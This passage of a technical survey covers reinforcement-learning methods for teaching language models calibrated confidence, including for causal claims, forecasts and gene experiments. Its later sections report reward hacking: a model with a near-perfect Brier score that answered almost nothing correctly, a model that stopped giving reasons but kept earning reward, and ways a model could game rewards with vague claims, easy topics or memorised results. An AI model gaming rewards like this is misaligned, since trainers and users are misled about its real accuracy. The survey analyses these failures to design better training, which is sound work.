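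Proper rewards can also leave models miscalibrated in different directions. Tan and colleagues designed some that penalize overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. All of them give the highest expected reward for reporting the honest probability, but the trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less. RLCR's reward penalizes both errors equally.

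### Few confidence values to learn from

In RL, a model learns from the answers it produces, so it can hardly learn to state 20% confidence if it almost never does so. Wang and colleagues found that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to maths questions, even though many of their answers were wrong.

The average training signal for any confidence value provably shrinks in proportion to how often the model uses that value. If the model outputs "20%" once in a thousand responses, a batch of 32 responses to the same question has only a 3% chance of including it. ConfTuner's loss removes sampling randomness, but its signal for each value is also proportional to the model's current probability of writing that value.

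When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model mostly switched between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. By contrast, Damani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B used the full range of confidence values after RLCR on HotpotQA. Their training questions often lacked essential evidence, which may be why the model expressed more doubt. Damani and colleagues' weaker results with Qwen3-8B are consistent with Wang and colleagues' later finding.

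As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a round of fine-tuning before RL. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 responses that were correct, and that response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not. If 30 were correct, the correct responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 equals the success rate of 60%. They then select equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. The model learns confidence from all of these examples, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

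This step improved average ECE and AUROC for all five RL methods tested. With RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. With Rewarding Doubt, ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.143 on maths and from 0.240 to 0.189 on other subjects. The method only works if 50 attempts at every question can be marked and the model sometimes changes its answer. Even on maths, 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100% before balancing, because the model had answered those questions correctly either never or every time.

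### The cost in accuracy

RLCR's theory implies that training for calibration needn't reduce accuracy, and Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on the tasks they trained for. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* and found larger losses. Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.9% of maths questions correctly after training that rewarded only correctness and 54.8% after RLCR. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to reason, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%.

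RL-ARC trains the model to give two numbers, one for confidence in its answer and one for confidence in its reasoning. It adds two penalties to RLCR's reward. The model loses reward for any difference between the two numbers when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. RL-ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama. It also reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on maths and from 0.20 to 0.16 on other subjects.

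The combined reward is no longer proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer and 40% in its reasoning. Smaller weights reduce this bias. Lowering stated confidence can help an initially overconfident model but could make a well-calibrated one underconfident. In Lee and Lee's tests on other subjects, the penalty for confident reasoning behind wrong answers accounted for the whole improvement in ECE. The other penalty, used alone, raised accuracy but made ECE slightly worse.

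### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future resemble causal questions more than quiz questions do, because the evidence often doesn't settle the answer. A model can attempt a maths problem 50 times and get some attempts right, but an event either happens or doesn't, so every forecast of it is scored against the same outcome.

A single outcome is a noisy guide to which forecast is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has a lower expected Brier penalty than a forecast of 90%. But the 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. It would take about 84 independent questions of this kind for the 70% forecast's average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

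The training algorithm can turn this noise into a drift towards extreme probabilities. Most of the experiments above use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers a question many times and training favours the answers with rewards above the group's average. The standard version also divides each reward's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

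Suppose a model's forecasts for an event are all close to q, and the event's true probability is p. If the event happens, slightly higher forecasts earn more, at a rate of 2(1 − q). If it doesn't, they earn less, at a rate of 2q. The average upward push is therefore

p × 2(1 − q) − (1 − p) × 2q = 2(p − q),

which is zero when q = p, as it should be. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same two rates, so dividing by it cancels them. The average push becomes

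p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive for any event that is more likely than not, regardless of the model's current forecast. Training would therefore push the forecast for an event with a 60% chance towards 100%, even though the scoring rule is proper.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on real forecasting questions without the division. Their model forecast about as accurately as OpenAI's much larger o1 and was better calibrated. Damani and colleagues adopted the same change for RLCR, and Tan and colleagues also leave out the division. Wang and colleagues describe the standard version, which includes it, so the division may have contributed to the narrow range of confidences they found. The argument is less exact for maths, though, because one group can contain both right and wrong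 answers.

### Causal questions in the test sets

None of these studies reports results for causal questions separately, but some of their test sets include such questions. MedQA, which is drawn from medical exams, has many questions about which disease explains a patient's symptoms. TruthfulQA includes myths about what causes what, such as what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. CommonsenseQA has some questions about everyday causes and consequences.

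Training Llama on TriviaQA with Rewarding Doubt lowered its ECE on MedQA from 0.45 to 0.11 and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE stayed at about 0.29, but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. ConfTuner lowered Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.38 to 0.20 but raised its AUROC only from 0.54 to 0.57. Each test set mixes causal questions with others, so these averages can't show whether confidence in the causal answers improved.

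The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone also looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, but only because its usual confidence of 85% to 100% happened to match its accuracy of about 90% there.

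## Applying calibration rewards to causal claims

Researchers have trained models to answer causal questions and to state calibrated probabilities, but they have seldom combined the two. The closest attempt used gene experiments, and the trained model's probabilities were well calibrated for interventions it had not seen. Anyone who wants the same calibration for claims about programmes and policies would have to build a training scheme from parts that researchers have so far tested separately.

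### Training on causal problems with computed answers

One way to teach causal reasoning is to show a model thousands of small examples of a rule, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C". In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a very small model from scratch on 175,000 such examples, all about chains of three to six variables. On branching graphs with 12 variables, it was right 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true claims it accepted with the share of accepted claims that were true, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, but only 28% of the claims it accepted were true.

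In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with RL. Each question gave a full causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables and asked for a probability, such as that of one variable's value if someone intervened to set another. On questions about associations and interventions, models with 7 or 32 billion parameters learned more from RL than from fine-tuning on the correct answers, and the gains extended to kinds of question they had not trained on. On counterfactual questions, RL did worse than fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to skip the calculation and guess.

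The answers in this study are probabilities that the model calculated, and they don't express its confidence in the calculation. A model that answers 0.37 may be sure or unsure that 0.37 is correct. The reward also required an almost exact match, so if the correct answer were 0.37, answers of 0.40 and 0.90 would be equally wrong.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write simulated causal systems as short programs, which a computer can run to answer any causal question about them. The variables had nonsense names, so prior knowledge didn't help. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on these systems, its accuracy rose from 15% to 39% on new systems with nonsense names and from 18% to 31% on medical ones. GPT-5.5, without this training, scored 45% and 61%. When the evidence fitted several answers to a counterfactual question, the scoring accepted any of them. A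 calibration test would have to score those questions differently, because the best response is to divide the probability among the possible answers.

All three studies measured accuracy, and none rewarded or tested stated confidence.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

A claim that one method will beat another on a benchmark is also partly causal. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks. A model read the research goal and both ideas, then predicted which had scored higher. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both presentation orders. Qwen3-8B scored 77% after fine-tuning and 71% after RL training to reason before answering, while GPT-5 scored 61%.

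These gains mostly disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Random guessing would score 25% if the guesses in the two orders were independent. But on the main test, the trained models picked the same idea in both orders more than 85% of the time. A model that guessed with the same consistency here would score about 43%, so 49% is weak evidence of skill.

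Results were better on 1,750 pairs from an earlier study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). The best trained model scored 67% on these pairs. In that study, untrained models such as o3 had done no better than guessing.

The RL reward was +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, plus a small amount for format, so it didn't reward the model for reporting doubt. It didn't reliably produce good reasoning either. One version stopped writing reasons but still earned the reward. Another justified choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

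### Calibrated probabilities for gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, came closest to training a language model to be calibrated about causal claims. They used data from a large set of experiments that altered one gene at a time with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and measured how the cells responded. They trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that altering a given gene would strongly affect a given measurement. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result.

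They tested the model on genes it had not seen altered in training. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. The same algorithm without division by the standard deviation gave 0.04, as did two other algorithms. AUROC was 0.69 with standard GRPO and 0.72 with the others. The reward was proper in every case, so the overconfidence came from the algorithm, as the calculation in the previous section predicts.

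This shows that a proper reward can calibrate a model on causal claims that real experiments have tested. But the training and test claims came from one dataset and had the same form. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested wider transfer by leaving one of four cell lines out of RL training. Scores fell slightly but stayed above those of the untrained model. Different cell lines share most of their biology, so this is a much smaller step than going from claims about schools to claims about hospitals.

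### A reward for one causal claim

The following scheme is based on this evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a school district is about to run a randomised trial of text-message reminders to parents, and the claim is "reminders raise attendance by at least two points". That wording leaves out the comparison, the pupils and the period, so the trainer first has to state the estimand. Any two people would mark this version the same way: "this trial will estimate that weekly reminders, compared with none, raise its pupils' average attendance over the school year by at least two percentage points".

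This claim is about the trial's estimate, so a user who wants a probability for the true effect still needs to apply the correction described earlier for noisy studies.

Next, the model reads the trial's registered plan, answers yes or no, and states its confidence. The prompt should make clear that this means confidence in the answer, not in the claim. The trial must report after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have read the result. Once the trial's estimate is available, the trainer compares it with two points and applies the RLCR reward. This reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty.

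Suppose 60% of claims like this one turn out to be true. These are the rewards for four possible answers:

| Answer and confidence | Reward if the claim is true | Reward if it is false | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| Yes, 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| No, 40% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| No, 90% | −0.81 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

The honest answer, yes at 60%, gets the highest reward on average. But single outcomes are noisy, so it would take about 43 independent trials for its average lead of 0.09 over yes at 90% to reach twice the lead's standard error.

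Since the model can't choose what the claim says, the trainer could also drop the yes-or-no answer and apply only the Brier penalty to the model's stated probability that the claim is true. Stating 60% would again score 0.09 better on average than stating 90%.

Suitable trials are scarce. Vivalt's main sample, for example, came from only 36 papers. A trainer might therefore start with thousands of claims that a computer or laboratory can settle, and save the trials for a last round of training and for testing. It is unclear how much calibration would carry over to the trials. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA was much less well calibrated on other datasets, and moving from computed answers to real trials may be harder.

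### When the training questions are unrepresentative

A scoring rule rewards calibration only on the questions the trainer asks. Suppose 80% of the training claims are true, but only 30% of the claims that users ask about are. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones gets its best training score by always stating 80%. It is then perfectly calibrated in training, with a Brier score of 0.16. In use, its score is

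0.3 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46

Stating the true base rate of 30% would score 0.21, and even answering 50% to everything would score 0.25.

A model that can partly tell true claims from false ones has the same problem, but a trainer who knows both base rates can correct its probabilities. The correction uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The base-rate odds are 4 in training and 3/7 in use, so the trainer multiplies the model's odds by (3/7)/4, or about 0.107. A claim to which the model gives 95% has odds of 19, which fall to about 2, or a probability of 67%. This works only if the true claims in use resemble the true claims in training and the false claims in use resemble the false claims in training.

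The gene experiments need this kind of correction. Bereket and Leskovec chose equal numbers of true and false claims for both training and testing. If only a tenth of the claims a biologist asked about were true, a stated confidence of 70% would have to be corrected to 21%.

The trainer could instead give false claims more weight in training. In the school example, each false claim would have to count about nine times as much as each true one, so a few false claims would dominate the training signal. Either remedy requires an estimate of the base rate among users' claims. Getting one means checking which claims in a random sample are true, and for many causal claims that would require new trials.

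### What to measure

A single calibration figure can hide large errors that cancel. Suppose a model states 70% for every claim in a test. Half the claims have computed answers, and 90% of these claims are true. Trials resolve the other half, of which 50% are true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, although it is 20 points off on each half. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each kind of claim (average effects, direct links, general statements and causes of single events) and for each kind of answer key.

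Each result also needs a comparison with the base rate, and one overall base rate may not be enough. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) warns that a model can score well on gene experiments just by predicting responses in genes that respond to many interventions. The paper's baseline uses each gene's usual response rate and ignores which intervention took place.

The same thing could happen with school programmes. Suppose a test has equal numbers of claims about attendance and exam results, and 80% of the attendance claims are true but only 20% of the exam claims are. A model that gives 80% to every attendance claim and 20% to every exam claim is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best constant forecast, and its AUROC is 0.80. Yet its forecasts don't distinguish programmes that work from those that don't, so its AUROC within each outcome is 0.5.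 Evaluators should report within-outcome AUROC alongside calibration.

Tests should also include false claims that sound plausible, since models often accept claims too readily. In *SynthPert* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini identified 62% of the genes whose activity rose after an intervention, but only 12% of the genes it picked were correct. Reversed and indirect versions of a claim are good choices because Kumar and colleagues found that models wrongly accepted them more often than other false links. The reversed version of "reminders directly raise attendance" is "better attendance leads schools to send reminders". If reminders raise exam results only by raising attendance, the indirect version is "reminders directly raise exam results".

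A trial of reminders can show whether they raise exam results, but not whether they do so only through attendance. It also can't show why schools normally send reminders, because chance decides who gets them in the trial. To check claims of these two kinds, evaluators would need other experiments, or causal graphs and simulations with known answers.

Finally, the test should hold out whole domains, not just individual questions. In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues included the name of each participant's village in the prompt, and their models learned the pilot results largely as facts about particular villages. The smaller of two payments appeared to raise vaccination by 22 percentage points in the pilot, but the models predicted only 2 to 7 points in the held-out villages, where the measured effect was 13. Testing on other people from the pilot villages would have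 made the models seem much better at predicting the payment's effect.

A test needs to hold out outcomes as well as treatments, because the models that Kolluri and colleagues tested generalized better to new treatments than to new outcomes after fine-tuning on social science experiments. A test of claims about schools might hold out all trials that measure exam results and all trials of reminders, and report the model's performance on each group separately.

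### Ways to game the reward

A model that writes its own claims can get a higher reward by making them vague. "Reminders can help some pupils attend more often" is hard to prove false, so the model could state 99% confidence and almost never be wrong. The trainer can prevent this by writing every claim from a template that specifies the treatment, comparison, population, outcome, threshold and date. But many useful claims don't fit the template, including most claims about single events. Training on the template also doesn't guarantee that the model will make careful claims in ordinary prose.

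A claim can be precise and still too easy to get right. Under RLCR, a model that reports its confidence honestly gets more reward, on average, for answers that are more likely to be right. If it can choose its topics, it will therefore prefer questions with obvious answers. A model that Tan and colleagues rewarded with the Brier score alone learned an extreme version of this strategy. In one test, it answered about 0.1% of questions correctly but had a nearly perfect Brier score, because it was confident that its answers were wrong.

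To keep the model from gaining reward by choosing easy claims, the trainer can choose the claims and require an answer to each one. If the model has to choose its own topics, the trainer can subtract the reward that a benchmark forecast would have earned on the same claim. A forecast of 95% then earns nothing if the benchmark forecast is also 95%. This requires a good benchmark for every claim, because with a poor one the model can again gain reward by choosing easy claims.

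A model can also learn to predict what gets published instead of what works. Suppose 50 of 100 trials find an effect of at least two points, and journals publish 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The published record then has 45 successes and 15 failures, so a model trained on it does best by learning a base rate of 75%, although the true rate is 50%. Leaderboards may have a similar bias, because researchers are less likely to submit methods that fail.

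The remedy is to list the claims from trial registries before any results exist, then collect every result, published or not. That takes years, and some researchers will never reply. If the 40 unpublished results in this example stayed missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

A model may repeat a result from its training data instead of predicting it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested an AI system on data related to a job-training experiment, which found that the program raised average earnings by $1,794. Many papers repeat this figure, so the researchers had to rule out that the system was reproducing it from memory.

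Recall is especially harmful in calibration training. Suppose a model remembers the results of half its training trials and is right 60% of the time on the others. It is right 80% of the time overall, so if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish memory from judgement, the reward teaches it to say 80%, even though it will be right only 60% of the time on new trials.

Trainers can avoid this by using only trials whose results were published after the model's training data ends, or unpublished studies such as those used in part of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Few such studies are available, and each is useful only for a short time because the next model's training data may include its results. Simulated systems with nonsense names, like those of Astorga and colleagues, can generate unlimited questions, but they remove the real-world knowledge that a model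 needs to judge whether reminders will work.
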